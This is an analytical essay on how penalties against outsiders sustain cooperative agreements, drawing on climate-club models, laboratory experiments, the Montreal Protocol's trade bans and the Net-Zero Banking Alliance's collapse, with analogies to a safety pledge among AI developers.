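The ten-developer example uses invented numbers. In *Climate Clubs*, Nordhaus (2015) used estimates of real trade flows, emissions and costs to study how large a penalty would have to be to induce countries to join. Members of his proposed club would maintain a minimum price on carbon dioxide emissions and charge a uniform tariff on all imports from non-members. He divided the world into 15 regions and tested all 44 combinations of four carbon prices, from $12.50 to $100 a ton, and 11 tariff rates, from zero to 10 per cent.

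With no tariff, no region joined at any carbon price. At $25 a ton, a 3 per cent tariff was enough to obtain all the potential gains from cooperation, and at $50, a 5 per cent tariff obtained nearly all of them. At $100, even a 10 per cent tariff did not bring in every region. With medium tariffs, the $100 club produced a lower average global carbon price than the $50 club, because most countries preferred to pay the tariff. Demanding more of members can therefore reduce what an agreement achieves, even when outsiders face a penalty.

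Nordhaus uses the United States as an example, assuming that all other high-income countries have joined at $25 a ton. Without a tariff, joining would leave the country $8.2 billion a year worse off. With a 4 per cent tariff, it would lose $15.6 billion in trade by staying out and gain $36.7 billion by joining, so joining would leave it $44.1 billion better off overall than staying out. Much of this advantage comes from charging tariffs on countries still outside, so it would shrink as they joined.

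Tariffs suit the club as a penalty on outsiders because, unlike most penalties, they can benefit the country that imposes them. When a large importer buys less, foreign sellers lower their prices, and if the tariff is small, that gain exceeds the damage to the importer's own economy. A cloud company that turns away a developer gains nothing comparable, so the finding that small tariffs work is weak evidence of how large a penalty AI companies would be willing to impose.

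More generally, the penalty need not match the offence. Many proposals would tax only the carbon emitted in making imported goods. Nordhaus found that such charges do little to attract members, because much of a country's pollution comes from producing things it does not export. The United States, for example, exported less than 1 per cent of the electricity it generated, so a border charge would barely affect its coal-fired power stations. A uniform tariff penalises all of an outsider's exports. By the same reasoning, refusing to buy one unsafe product would put less pressure on a developer than threatening its whole supply of computing power.

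In *The potential of trade sanctions to overcome the small coalition paradox*, Sesmero and Evans (2022) reviewed the theoretical literature and judged trade sanctions a particularly promising way to enlarge coalitions. They also found little research on how sanctions interact with other incentives, especially when the parties deal with each other repeatedly.

Nordhaus's optimistic results depend on two assumptions. The first is that countries can get past any tipping point. His computer program searches for stable coalitions by letting randomly chosen groups of regions join or leave together whenever the whole group would benefit. In the ten-developer example, two outsiders facing a coalition of four could raise their payoffs from 1.6 to 2.5 by joining at the same time, although neither would join alone. Barrett and Dannenberg (2019), in *Coercive Trade Agreements for Supplying Global Public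 Goods*, criticised this method for concealing how hard coordination might be.

The other assumption is that outsiders don't retaliate. Nordhaus proposed amending international trade law to prohibit retaliation. Barrett and Dannenberg replied that a promise not to retaliate isn't credible, since a country refrains from imposing tariffs only when it expects others to refrain too.

### Retaliation

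Suppose each outsider in the ten-developer example can retaliate by reducing each signatory's payoff by 0.6. A sixth developer would now get 0.1 by joining and 2 by staying out. A seventh would get 1.7 by joining and 2.4 by staying out. The eighth is the first to gain by joining, getting 3.3 rather than 2.8. A pledge signed by all ten is still stable because no outsiders remain to retaliate, but the pledge now needs at least eight signatories to keep members from leaving.

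Small groups suffer most because their members face many hostile outsiders. A member of a group of five has five outsiders against it, while a developer that left would have only four signatories against it. Hagen and Schneider (2021) found that if outsiders retaliate, sanctions make small coalitions less attractive to their members and large ones more attractive. *Boon or Bane?* (Hagen and Schneider, 2017), a draft of that article, puts the threshold at (N + 1)/2 for N identical countries, or 5.5 when N is ten. The advantage of membership must also outweigh the 2.5 that a developer saves by staying out, which is why the example needs eight signatories.

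The draft then tested the idea with a detailed model of world trade and energy use. It used the same 15 regions as Nordhaus, let outsiders retaliate with equal tariffs, and checked all 32,767 possible coalitions. High enough tariffs could still hold a worldwide coalition together, but a world with no coalition was also stable. The smallest coalition that could survive retaliation generally accounted for well over half of world output.

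In most of the scenarios, introducing tariffs would therefore have destroyed the coalition that existed without them. At a climate cost of $50 per ton of carbon dioxide, for example, a coalition with 32 per cent of world output was stable without sanctions, but a 1 per cent tariff with retaliation left no coalition stable. Hagen and Schneider concluded that sanctions can help only after a sufficiently large coalition has already formed. In the published article, they identify the United States and Europe as essential members and warn that a larger coalition may leave the world worse off, because the damage to trade can exceed the environmental gain.

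These figures depend on the model's estimates of trade and climate damage, and no comparable model exists for AI developers. The order of events is more likely to apply to AI developers. If a few safety-minded companies began by boycotting everyone else, they could make membership less attractive, particularly if they boycotted companies that sell them cloud capacity or distribute their models.

Asking less of those outside the core group can reduce the conflict. Iverson (2024) modelled a climate club with two tiers, in which second-tier countries avoid tariffs by charging a fixed fraction of the first tier's average carbon price. This gives first-tier countries an extra reason to cut emissions, because raising their own price also raises the second tier's. In the model, the stable first tier consists of the United States and the European Union, and the arrangement achieves about a third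 of the efficient level of emission cuts, which is still four and a half times what countries would do without an agreement.

### Laboratory games

In most models, parties are assumed to calculate correctly and care only about their own payoffs. Experiments can test how people actually behave when cooperation requires a sacrifice, and whether they need penalties to cooperate. The mildest alternative to penalties is pledge and review, used in the 2015 Paris climate agreement, in which each country announces its own target and others assess its progress.

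*An Experimental Investigation into 'Pledge and Review' in Climate Negotiations* (Barrett and Dannenberg, 2016) tested the approach on 195 students in groups of five. Each student had 5 cheap chips worth €0.10 each and 15 expensive chips worth €1 each, to keep or contribute. Each contributed chip paid every member of the group €0.05. If the group contributed 50 or fewer of its 100 chips, a "catastrophe" was certain and cost each member €20. Each chip beyond 50 lowered the probability of catastrophe by 2 percentage points. The group earned the most if everyone contributed all their chips, but each student could earn more by keeping some.

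The students chose a group target, announced individual pledges and then contributed in two stages. In three of the four versions, they also graded one another, either after the pledges, between the two contributions or at the end. Grading raised the targets and pledges but had little effect on contributions. Contributions rose most when students knew they would be graded at the end. They were then 19 per cent higher than without grading, a difference of borderline statistical significance, and the average probability of catastrophe fell from 84 to 62 per cent.

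Students who pledged little nearly always gave little, but so did many who pledged a lot. Free riders also led others, who saw what they had done, to cut their own contributions. The six groups that gave 50 chips or fewer averaged 1.66 free riders in the first stage, compared with 0.09 in the 11 groups that gave at least 75. Pledges may have worked better in this experiment than they would in real life, because everyone could see exactly what everyone else had contributed.

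In *Can the Paris Agreement deliver ambitious climate cooperation?*, Cherry, Kallbekken and colleagues (2021) also found that pledge and review did not improve cooperation in the laboratory, though they thought it could act as a safeguard. It has raised contributions in some other experiments, so the outcome appears to depend on the design.

Barrett and Dannenberg's 2019 experiment added a penalty. Its 600 students, again in groups of five, voted on which of two games to play. In the ordinary game, a student could cooperate or free ride without affecting trade. In the linked game, cooperators and free riders lost the benefit of trading with each other. The students saw only coloured cards and tables of payoffs, with no mention of trade. The payoffs already included the penalty and the retaliation, so no student had to decide whether to punish anyone. The experiment therefore tests whether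 people can coordinate when a penalty is certain, but not whether they would accept a loss to impose one.

When trade was valuable, each student earned 22 tokens in either game if everyone cooperated. A lone free rider earned 25 in the ordinary game but only 13 in the linked one. A lone cooperator earned 14 in the ordinary game and 2 in the linked one. Linking therefore made free riding unattractive if most others cooperated, but made cooperation much riskier if they did not. In a version where trade was worth less, the tipping point rose from three cooperators out of five to four.

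Barrett and Dannenberg compared two ways of adopting the linked game. Under the unilateral rule, a single vote imposed it on the whole group, and everyone remained free to cooperate or not. Under the multilateral rule, it took effect only if enough students voted for it to reach the tipping point, and those who had voted for it had to cooperate for the next five rounds. This rule works like a minimum participation clause.

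When trade was valuable, 19 of the 20 groups tried the linked game under each rule. Fifteen of them coordinated very successfully under the unilateral rule, and almost all did under the multilateral rule. The rules differed more when trade was less valuable. All 20 groups tried linking under the unilateral rule, but fewer than half coordinated successfully. Under the multilateral rule, only 40 per cent of groups adopted the linked game at the first vote, but 75 per cent had adopted it by the last, and every student in those groups then cooperated.

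Unilateral groups also rarely recovered after failing to coordinate. In 15 of 18 cases, they failed again or abandoned linking at the next vote. Groups that were slow to vote for the multilateral version still had a good chance of adopting it later. For an AI pledge, this suggests waiting for enough signatures may be safer than starting a boycott early, at least if the penalty is weak and time allows.

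In a third version, the group still needed a majority to adopt the linked game, but those who voted for it were not bound by their vote. This worked no better than the unilateral rule. In *The Decision to Link Trade Agreements*, which reports the final results, Barrett and Dannenberg (2022) concluded that success required both agreement by a majority and a commitment that bound that majority.

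## The Montreal Protocol's trade restrictions

The 1987 Montreal Protocol contains the best-known penalty on outsiders of any environmental agreement. The protocol mainly targeted chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), ozone-depleting chemicals used in refrigerators, air conditioners and spray cans. Production and consumption of CFCs fell by more than 80 per cent within a decade, according to Dugoua (2021), and every member of the United Nations eventually joined.

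Barrett credits the trade restrictions with much of the treaty's success. But the treaty also gave poorer countries more time to comply and money to help them do so, and some of the largest producers had their own reasons to support it, so its success alone does not show that the restrictions worked.

### Limits and the threshold for starting

The original text, reprinted in the UK Foreign and Commonwealth Office's *Montreal Protocol on Substances that Deplete the Ozone Layer* (1990), set each country's limits relative to its own 1986 levels. Developed countries had to freeze their consumption of the main CFCs from mid-1989, then cut it to 80 per cent of the 1986 level from July 1993 and to 50 per cent from July 1998. For halons, used in fire extinguishers, the treaty required only a freeze, from early 1992. Similar limits applied to production, with small allowances so that producers could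 supply developing countries.

The treaty limited both production and consumption, which it defined as production plus imports minus exports. With a limit on production alone, a country could have closed its factories and bought the same chemicals from a country outside the treaty. Barrett argues that limiting consumption as well reduced this leakage and so made joining more attractive.

The treaty also had a demanding minimum participation clause. Under the UNEP Ozone Secretariat's *Article 16*, it could take effect on January 1, 1989 only if at least eleven parties, representing two-thirds of estimated global consumption in 1986, had ratified it. Enough had done so by that date, so the parties already made up most of the market when the first trade ban began a year later. Hagen and Schneider's model supports this order, with a large coalition first and penalties afterwards.

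### Article 4, step by step

Article 4 governs trade with states outside the treaty. The 1987 version set most of its deadlines by counting from the treaty's entry into force, which gives the following sequence:

1. From January 1990, each party had to ban imports of the controlled chemicals from non-parties. A producer that stayed outside lost its customers in every signatory country.
2. From January 1993, developing-country parties could no longer export the chemicals to non-parties. Other parties could still do so, but the treaty counted those exports as part of their own consumption. The amended text in the UNEP Ozone Secretariat's *Article 4* bans such exports for all parties.
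3. By January 1992, the parties had to list products containing the chemicals, such as refrigerators. Each party then had a year from the date the list took effect to ban imports of those products from non-parties, unless it had formally objected to the list.
4. By January 1994, the parties had to decide whether they could also restrict products made with the chemicals but not containing them, such as circuit boards cleaned with a CFC solvent.

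The parties never banned imports from non-parties of goods made with CFCs but not containing them. In 1993 they concluded, in the UNEP Ozone Secretariat's *Decision V/17*, that such a ban was not feasible "at this stage". Customs officers can test a refrigerator for CFCs, but they can't tell by inspecting a clean circuit board whether its maker used CFCs to clean it.

The rule on exports gave rich producers a reason to stop selling to non-parties even before the amendment. Suppose a country produced 125 units in 1986, exported 25 and consumed 100. From July 1993 it could produce at most 100 units and consume at most 80. If it produced 100 and exported 20 to another party, its consumption would be 80. If it sold those 20 units to a non-party, they would count as its own consumption, bringing the total to 100. It would have to cut its use at home by 20 units to make that sale.

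Parties also had to discourage exports of CFC technology to non-parties, and could not offer new subsidies, loans or insurance for the export of factories that would help non-parties make the chemicals. These rules made it harder for an outsider to build its own industry in response to the bans. They did not apply to technology for recycling or replacing the chemicals.

Under paragraph 8, a country that had not joined the treaty could avoid the import bans if a meeting of the parties found that it fully complied with the treaty's limits and had submitted data to prove it. The bans therefore applied only to free riders, as Barrett thinks they should.

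Under paragraph 9, which was added later, a state that has not accepted the limits on a particular chemical counts as a non-party for that chemical, even if it joined the original treaty. Without this rule, a country could have signed the 1987 text, refused every later amendment and still traded freely in newly regulated substances. The parties have since extended the same system to hydrofluorocarbons, powerful greenhouse gases that replaced many CFCs.

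### Time and money for developing countries

Article 5 let developing countries delay the cuts by ten years if they consumed less than 0.3 kilograms of the chemicals per person a year. During the delay, they could increase their consumption up to that level. A country of 100 million people could use up to 30,000 tonnes a year, weighted by how much damage each chemical does to ozone.

A country that imported its CFCs could therefore get more of them in the short term by joining. An outsider risked losing its suppliers in 1993, while a member could keep buying throughout the grace period. Many developing countries joined early partly because membership initially required little of them. *Who will win the ozone game*, a game-theoretic analysis of the treaty, identified the grace period as a source of instability. It also argued that developing countries had failed to use their strong bargaining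 position to obtain larger payments.

The 1987 text contained only a general promise to help arrange aid. An amendment agreed in 1990 created the Multilateral Fund, through which rich countries pay developing countries' costs of complying. Barrett reports that contributions had reached $2.27 billion by July 2007. The fund's 14-state executive committee could reject spending plans. *The Experience of the Montreal Protocol* (DeSombre 2000) describes how, at its third meeting, the committee rejected every work programme submitted by the agencies running the fund's projects, because the plans were confusing and overlapped.

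The treaty came to require much larger cuts after countries had joined. DeSombre points to an unusual procedure that lets two-thirds of the parties tighten the limits on chemicals already covered. The new limits bind every party within months, including those that voted against them, without ratification. Developed countries had accepted a 50 per cent cut in CFCs, and such changes turned it into a complete phase-out by 1996. A government that disliked the faster timetable could avoid it only by leaving the treaty, which would have exposed it to the trade bans.

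Forty-six states signed the original agreement. An OECD case study from 1997 counted 163 ratifications, and DeSombre counted 170 by September 1999. The Climate Leadership Council's *An International Climate Success Story* dates universal ratification to 2009. States were slower to ratify later amendments. By September 1999, only 99 had ratified the 1992 Copenhagen amendments, which covered additional chemicals.

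### Did the trade restrictions bring countries in?

Barrett argues that the trade restrictions worked, and that the parties never had to impose them because the threat was enough. But the import ban applied from January 1990, when many countries had not yet joined, so some of them must have faced an actual barrier rather than just a threat. His claim about the threat fits the final outcome better, since every country has now joined, leaving none to penalise.

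India is the clearest example of a country that changed its mind. It had planned to expand its production and use of CFCs and at first refused to join. According to Inside Climate News' *Why the Paris Climate Agreement Might be Doomed to Fail*, India joined in 1992 because its potential export market was shrinking as more countries signed, and because it had been promised payments to phase out CFCs. The trade bans and the fund both took shape between 1990 and 1993, so we can't tell from the date of India's decision which mattered more.

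#### Evidence from ratification dates

*Estimating Strategic Models of International Treaty Formation* (Wagner 2016) models ratification as a game in which each government decides in every period whether to join or wait. In the model, the net benefit of membership rises over time, so the main question is how one country's decision affects the timing of others. Each ratification should delay the next if members' efforts let outsiders free ride, but speed it up if it makes staying out more costly.

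Wagner estimated the model from the dates on which countries ratified the Montreal Protocol. According to *The Participation Dilemma* (Bellelli, Aftab and Scarpa, 2022), a survey of research on why countries ratify environmental treaties, Wagner used a survival model, which estimates how long it takes for an event to happen. It included other countries' ratifications, weighted by their ties to the country in question.

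Ratification by some countries encouraged others to ratify. On average, this shortened the time to ratification by 12 per cent, or 208 days, which implies that countries would otherwise have taken almost five years. Economic dependence and trade had the strongest influence, ahead of concerns about reputation and fairness. According to the survey, trade relationships reduced the time by 11 per cent, and the explicit trade ban suggests that this effect was probably larger than it would be for most treaties.

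This is good evidence of the tipping process that Barrett describes, but the effect is modest. Joining seven months earlier does not show that a country would otherwise have stayed out forever. Trade partners may also influence each other in ways unrelated to Article 4, such as through diplomatic pressure.

A comparison across treaties helps with that last problem. Bellelli and colleagues describe a 2002 study by Neumayer of 175 countries and six environmental treaties. The study found that how much a country traded was related to its participation in the three treaties that restrict trade (the Montreal Protocol, the Rotterdam Convention on hazardous chemicals, and CITES, which covers endangered species), but found no significant relationship for the Kyoto Protocol or the other two. If trade just made countries more cooperative, it should have mattered for all six. However, six treaties are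 a small sample, and those that restrict trade differ from the others in many ways.

#### Countries that needed little persuasion

Some of the most important members probably had enough reason to join without a penalty. Barrett acknowledges that ozone depletion harms every country, that the damage is large, mainly from skin cancer deaths, and that replacing the chemicals was fairly cheap. Bellelli and colleagues cite a 2003 study by Beron, Murdoch and Vijverberg that found only weak incentives to free ride on the Montreal Protocol.

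If countries had only a weak incentive to free ride, the trade restrictions would be less necessary. They would also be more likely to work on any country that did need persuading, since even a mild penalty could outweigh a small gain from staying out.

DeSombre reports that most OECD countries phased out the chemicals faster than the treaty required, which also suggests that the original targets were not a great burden for rich countries. One interpretation is that they would have made large cuts anyway, as Finus reported for several other treaties, but DeSombre argues that such a fundamental change in industry would have been inconceivable without international rules. Either way, early cuts by rich countries are little evidence of why poorer countries joined.

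#### Industry and substitutes

The history only partly supports another common explanation, that chemical companies already had cheap substitutes and wanted a treaty that would create a market for them. DuPont, the leading US producer, stopped looking for most CFC substitutes in the early 1980s and resumed only in 1986, when negotiations were under way. That year, the US industry's association said it did not expect fully satisfactory alternatives in the foreseeable future. Many of the substitutes that eventually appeared cost five to ten times as much as the CFCs they replaced.

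Accounts of the industry's position also differ. DeSombre writes that DuPont and the industry association called for international regulation during the negotiations because they expected strict US rules and did not want foreign rivals to escape them. Stephen Andersen, who worked on the issue at the US Environmental Protection Agency, told Inside Climate News that industry opposed the treaty until it was signed and was "flabbergasted" when it passed. Both accounts can be true if the companies wanted international rules but weaker ones than they got. Companies also disagreed among themselves. *Global Climate Policy Durability Amid American Backtracking* notes that some, including major US firms, were already acquiring expertise and patents in newer chemicals and saw an advantage in spreading those chemicals worldwide.

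Attitudes changed quickly after the treaty was signed. Andersen recalled that company representatives at an event in Montreal had disclosed almost no alternatives to CFCs, but found far more than they had expected once the treaty existed. In 1988 DuPont and AT&T announced competitively priced substitutes for some uses, including electronics and food packaging. Governments helped by making CFCs more expensive. The US tax, weighted by each chemical's effect on ozone, rose from $1.37 a pound in 1990 to $5.35 in 1995, and by the mid-1990s many of the chemicals cost three times what they would have without it.

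Industry support therefore resulted partly from the treaty, and the trade restrictions probably helped to secure that support. Few companies would have invested in substitutes that cost five times as much as CFCs if customers could have imported CFCs from a country outside the treaty.

The evidence suggests that countries joined for different reasons. The states that brought the treaty into force did so before any trade ban applied, and they had strong reasons to act because of the benefits to their own health and industries. They could foresee the bans, but fear of exclusion was probably not their main motive, since together they would make up most of the market. Fear of losing trade is a much more plausible motive for the developing countries that joined in the 1990s, alongside payments and a lenient timetable. Bellelli and colleagues cite several studies in which financial assistance made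 ratification more likely, so the fund probably had an effect of its own.

### The contrast with Kyoto

The Kyoto Protocol had nothing like Article 4. It limited emissions inside a country's borders, so a member could move closer to its target by importing goods it had previously made. Bellelli and colleagues describe two studies of this leakage by Aichele and Felbermayr. The first found that Kyoto reduced the exports of countries with targets by around 10 per cent, with the largest effect in energy-intensive industries. The second found that the carbon emitted in making their imports rose by 8 per cent. Bellelli and colleagues suspect that the export estimate is too high, because Chinese and Indian exports were growing rapidly in the same period. But if it is even partly right, Kyoto shifted business to outsiders, the opposite of Montreal's effect.

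Leakage also made members willing to promise less. Canada and Japan feared losing business to the United States after it announced that it would not ratify the Kyoto Protocol. Barrett reports that they demanded generous credit for carbon absorbed by their forests and land before they would ratify. The credit kept them in the agreement but reduced the emissions cuts they had to make.

Kyoto set no emission limits for developing countries, whereas Montreal required the same phase-out from them as from everyone else, after a delay. Kyoto's limits also covered only five years, while Montreal's were permanent. CFCs also warm the climate, and by one estimate that Barrett cites, Montreal had already cut greenhouse-gas emissions four times as much as Kyoto aimed to.

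Adding a trade ban to Kyoto would have been complicated. Making almost any product takes energy, and two identical items from the same country can involve very different emissions, depending on how the factory's electricity was generated. A tariff based on those emissions would raise the same measurement problem that prevented Article 4's fourth step. A uniform tariff like the one Nordhaus proposed avoids this problem but risks retaliation. Cutting carbon emissions also costs far more than replacing CFCs, so we cannot tell from Kyoto's failure how much of Montreal's success was due to its trade penalty.

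### Why the penalty was cheap and credible

A few countries produced the controlled chemicals. According to the Climate Leadership Council, all the major producers, including the United States, France, Germany and Japan, were among the original members. Non-members therefore had few places to buy the chemicals outside the agreement, and members lost little supply by refusing to buy from non-members. Article 4 also required every member to apply the bans, so no government had to decide on its own whether to punish a trading partner.

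CFCs were physical goods that customs officers could stop at a border, an advantage that advanced AI chips may share. Even so, DeSombre reports industry estimates that up to 20 per cent of the CFCs in use in the 1990s may have come from the black market, and in some US ports only narcotics smuggling was worth more. New CFCs were hard to tell from recycled ones, which remained legal, and smugglers could declare that a shipment was only passing through. The India Environment Portal's *Measure for measure* describes how the parties responded by agreeing to license every import and export from 2000. The Environmental Investigation Agency's *Briefing to the Informal Meeting on Facilitating Implementation of the Montreal Protocol* (2025) cites a later review of 20 countries that found that licensing systems varied widely and few had been properly assessed.

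Smuggling mainly helped buyers in signatory countries evade taxes and phase-outs. It was less useful to a country outside the protocol, which would have needed a reliable market for a whole industry. Large companies avoided black-market CFCs because they were illegal and often impure.

The bans also benefited companies in the countries that imposed them. Each signatory had capped its consumption, so any CFCs it imported from a non-member would have taken sales from producers in member countries. The bans protected those producers while they developed substitutes, and each new member became another market for them. DeSombre notes that much of the Multilateral Fund's money also went to companies in developed countries, for equipment, chemicals and expertise.

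## The collapse of the Net-Zero Banking Alliance

The Net-Zero Banking Alliance was a voluntary climate pledge among banks that opened in April 2021, grew to more than 140 banks and closed in October 2025. Unlike the Montreal Protocol, it did not penalize those who stayed outside, and US politicians put its members at a disadvantage. Because its members were competing companies, it is in some ways a closer parallel to an AI safety pledge than a treaty between states is.

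### What the banks promised

The alliance began with 43 banks, and the UN Environment Programme's finance initiative provided its secretariat. UNFCCC's *New Financial Alliance for Net Zero Emissions Launches* (2021) announced both the alliance and the Glasgow Financial Alliance for Net Zero, an umbrella group for climate pledges across the financial industry. Mark Carney, then a UN special envoy, chaired the umbrella group.

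A bank's own buildings emit little, so the promise mainly concerned financed emissions, the emissions of the companies a bank lends to or invests in. In the commitment statement of the Net-Zero Banking Alliance (2021), members promised to bring these emissions to net zero by 2050, on a path consistent with 1.5°C of warming. The alliance's *Governance arrangements* (2023) gave each bank 18 months after joining to set a target for 2030 or sooner in at least one priority sector, and 36 months to cover all or most of the high-emitting sectors on the alliance's list. Each bank also had to report its progress every year.

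The commitment initially left out the bonds and shares that banks help their clients to sell, and banks could depart from the target-setting guidelines if they explained why. Even so, Sastry, Verner and Marques-Ibanez (2024), in *Business as Usual*, called the alliance one of the strictest climate initiatives for banks, partly because members had to get a third party to check their targets within four years.

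The alliance could expel members, but expulsion only removed a bank's name from the public list. If the secretariat found that a bank was breaking its commitment, it first agreed a plan and a timetable with the bank. If that failed, a steering group of 12 banks and one UN representative could declare the bank inactive for up to six months or expel it. A bank could also get its name removed by giving a week's notice, so the threat of expulsion could not deter a bank that was prepared to leave. The alliance also had no minimum participation clause, so each bank's deadlines ran from the day it joined, regardless of how many of its rivals had signed.

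### Complaints from both sides

US banks threatened to leave as early as 2022. The UN-backed Race to Zero campaign, which reviewed the alliance's standards, had proposed that members phase out fossil-fuel financing. GTR's *Six big US banks pull out of Net Zero Banking Alliance* reports that JPMorgan and Bank of America were among those threatening to quit over stricter enforcement. The alliance's chair, Tracey McDermott, then wrote to the 119 members that only the alliance could change its guidelines, according to American Banker's *Bankers told they can ignore binding fossil-finance restrictions*.

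By March 2024 the alliance had 143 members with $74 trillion in capital. BusinessLIVE's *UN-backed bank group seeks to avoid departures with new climate guidelines* (2024) described that month's proposed update to the guidelines as a compromise, under which banks would be asked to disclose more but would not have to coordinate their actions. Members approved the update, which extended their targets to capital-markets business from November 2025.

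Greener banks thought all this was too weak. The German bank GLS, a founding member, left in 2023 after campaigners reported that the alliance's largest banks had put $270 billion into fossil-fuel expansion since joining. "What sense does it make to be in an alliance like that?" a GLS spokesperson asked in The Japan Times (2024). *Tracking the Net Zero Banking Alliance*, a page by the campaign group BankTrack, reports that three other members complained that the 2024 guidelines gave banks too much latitude.

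### The departures

Goldman Sachs left the alliance on December 6, 2024, a month after Donald Trump won the US presidential election. Wells Fargo followed on December 20, and The Brussels Times' *Major US banks leave UN-backed global financial alliance* reported that Citi and Bank of America had left by the end of the year. MPA's *Major US banks exit net-zero alliance* describes a December 31 letter to members in which the head of the secretariat predicted more US departures. Morgan Stanley announced its exit two days later. Bloomberg's *JPMorgan Quits Climate Finance Group, Following Citi, BofA* (2025) reported on January 7 that JPMorgan, the last of the six big US banks in the alliance, had left.

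Four Canadian banks announced their exits on January 17. Bank of Nova Scotia left the same month, and when Royal Bank of Canada disclosed its exit on January 31, none of Canada's biggest banks remained (Bloomberg, *RBC Quits Climate Group as Canadian Banks Follow Wall Street*, 2025). Sumitomo Mitsui was the first to leave in Japan, on March 4. The Japan Times (2025) attributed the exits to pressure on lenders operating in the United States and to a wish for more flexibility on climate targets. Nomura and Mitsubishi UFJ left later in March.

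The alliance responded by loosening its requirements. On April 15 it announced that members had voted "overwhelmingly" for new guidance, which let them aim for warming "well below" 2°C while striving for 1.5°C. Critics pointed out in a statement carried by Leasing Life that the new guidelines only made recommendations, whereas the old ones had required banks to set targets or explain why they hadn't. The alliance also dropped the requirement to cover capital-markets business before it had taken effect. The Dutch bank Triodos quit the same day, according to GTR's *Net Zero Banking Alliance backpedals on climate goals*.

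The weaker terms did not stop large European banks from leaving. HSBC left in July, Barclays on August 1 and UBS, another founding member, on August 7. On August 27 the steering group asked members to vote on ending the alliance as a membership body, and UNEP FI (2025) announced that the alliance would pause its activities during the vote. The remaining banks agreed, and the alliance stopped operating on October 3. Its guidance stayed online for any bank to use.

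Most members never left. *Barclays Joins Wall Street-Led Exodus From Net-Zero Alliance* gives 144 banks in October 2024 and 126 in August 2025, a fall of only an eighth. But the banks that left were very large. *What does the NZBA exodus tell us about banks' climate ambitions?*, from the Dutch bank ABN AMRO, puts the loss from the US and Canadian exits alone at 22 per cent of the members' combined assets. Among those that left, Bank of America, Citi, Morgan Stanley, HSBC and Mitsubishi UFJ had held seats on the steering group.

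### Penalties for belonging

Political pressure had begun well before the exits. In 2021 Texas passed a law that requires state pension funds to sell their holdings in financial companies that "boycott" energy companies. It also bars public bodies from awarding large contracts to companies that boycott energy companies. Other Republican-led states passed similar laws, so a bank that promised to cut its financed emissions risked losing public business. In October 2022, 19 state attorneys general demanded documents from the six big US banks about their membership in the alliance.

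Members of Congress added a second threat, alleging that membership broke antitrust law, which restricts agreements between competitors. On November 27, 2024, Texas and ten other states sued the asset managers BlackRock, Vanguard and State Street, alleging that they had used their combined shareholdings in coal producers to hold down output. The states cited the companies' participation in climate groups as evidence of coordination. Goldman Sachs left the banking alliance nine days after the suit was filed. In August 2025 a federal judge allowed most of the case to proceed.

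A bank could reduce its exposure to these threats by leaving the alliance while keeping its own climate policy. The Canadian banks, for example, said they remained committed to their climate work. The pressure therefore fell most heavily on the joint promise, which could have reassured each bank about what its rivals would do. The pressure also grew with how much the promise required of banks. *Exodus by Wall Street banks from climate group worries advocates* (Jessop, Withers and Azhar) reports that Republicans had warned banks about membership, particularly if it led to reduced financing.

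#### Insurers and asset managers

The insurers' alliance broke up first. It lost about half its members in 2023. NTD's *As Banks Quit UN Climate Alliance, Critics Say Too Soon to Declare* reports that the reinsurer Munich Re cited "material antitrust risks" when it left. In 2024 the UN replaced the alliance with a discussion forum that did not require insurers to set targets.

The asset managers' initiative suspended its activities in January 2025, shortly after BlackRock left (ESG Dive, 2025). It later announced a relaunch with a commitment that no longer held signatories to net zero by 2050. All three groups ended up with weaker requirements or no members.

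### Did membership change lending?

Sastry and colleagues used the European Central Bank's records of nearly all company loans in the euro area to examine the alliance's effects. Of 331 banking groups, 34 had joined. The members had average assets of €446 billion, compared with about €30 billion for the rest, and lent a larger share of their money to mining, a category that includes coal, oil and gas.

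The study measured how a member's lending to the sectors it had targeted changed relative to its lending to other sectors, and compared that difference with the same difference at banks outside the alliance. In some versions, it compared members and non-members lending to the same company. Simply comparing loans before and after a bank joined would mislead, because an oil company might borrow less for its own reasons.

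Members did not cut lending to their targeted sectors any more than other banks did. The estimates rule out a reduction of more than 2.6 per cent, or 4 per cent for mining, with 95 per cent confidence. Members did not charge polluters higher interest rates or expand their financing of renewable power projects faster than other banks. Their borrowers were no more likely to set climate targets or cut their emissions. However, most of these banks joined in 2021 and the paper dates from April 2024, so it covers less than three years of membership. The banks' first targets were for 2030.

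Members' overall environmental, social and governance ratings, which many investors use, rose by more than half a notch after they joined (the step from AA to AAA is one notch). A bank could therefore improve its reputation by joining, without changing its lending.

Other research mostly supports this. *Industrial Composition of Syndicated Loans and Banks' Climate Commitments* (Hale, Meisenbacher and colleagues, 2026) studied 59 banking groups that made nearly 40 per cent of the world's syndicated loans, which several banks fund together. Between 2015 and 2022 the banks reduced their exposure to high-emission industries whether or not they had signed a climate pledge. The study mainly covers three other pledges, though it also checked net-zero commitments. *Cross-border Green Lending* (Capera Romero and Artiga Gonzalez, 2025), however, found that green lending rose after banks joined the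 alliance, mostly in rich countries. Conventional loans to green sectors often fell substantially at the same time, so some of the increase may have come from relabelling conventional loans as green.

An earlier pledge had more effect. In *Carbon Emissions and the Bank-Lending Channel*, Kacperczyk and Peydró (2026) studied banks that made commitments between 2015 and 2018 through the Science Based Targets initiative, which checks companies' climate targets. Their sample covered 2,216 companies worldwide. After a company's banks had committed, direct emissions one standard deviation higher were associated with a fall of about 5.5 per cent in its total debt. The companies evidently could not replace all the lost credit by borrowing from other lenders.

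The high emitters that lost credit shrank and invested less, but their emissions did not fall. They improved their environmental ratings mainly through better communication. Kacperczyk and Peydró suggest that the early commitments changed lending because banks made them before such promises became the norm. Banks that sign early may already intend to act, while a popular pledge also attracts banks that want the reputation.

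### Why the alliance fell apart

The lending studies suggest that the alliance had little depth, and its collapse probably made little difference to emissions. But shallowness alone doesn't explain why banks left, because they had no reason to break a promise that was no burden to keep.

Yildirim and Vanwalleghem (2026) found in *The rise and demise of the Net-Zero Banking Alliance* that founding members' shares fell by an average of 2 per cent when they joined, while later signings and exits had no significant effect on share prices. They infer that investors at first thought the commitment credible and costly. Investors may have overestimated how much lending would change or foreseen legal trouble.

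In Mongabay's *Banking alliance aimed at limiting fossil fuel investments collapses* (2025), Allison Fajans-Turner of the Rainforest Action Network, an environmental group, said banks were "getting cold feet" because they would soon have to produce detailed transition plans. That may have influenced the first banks that left, but it is a poorer explanation for HSBC, Barclays and UBS, which left after the April vote had turned requirements into recommendations.

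Politics better explains the order of events. US banks left first, right after an election, followed by Canadian and Japanese banks, several of which have large US businesses. But the six US banks had stayed for two years after the attorneys general demanded their documents, so an investigation alone was not enough to make them leave. The election and the BlackRock suit both made punishment more likely.

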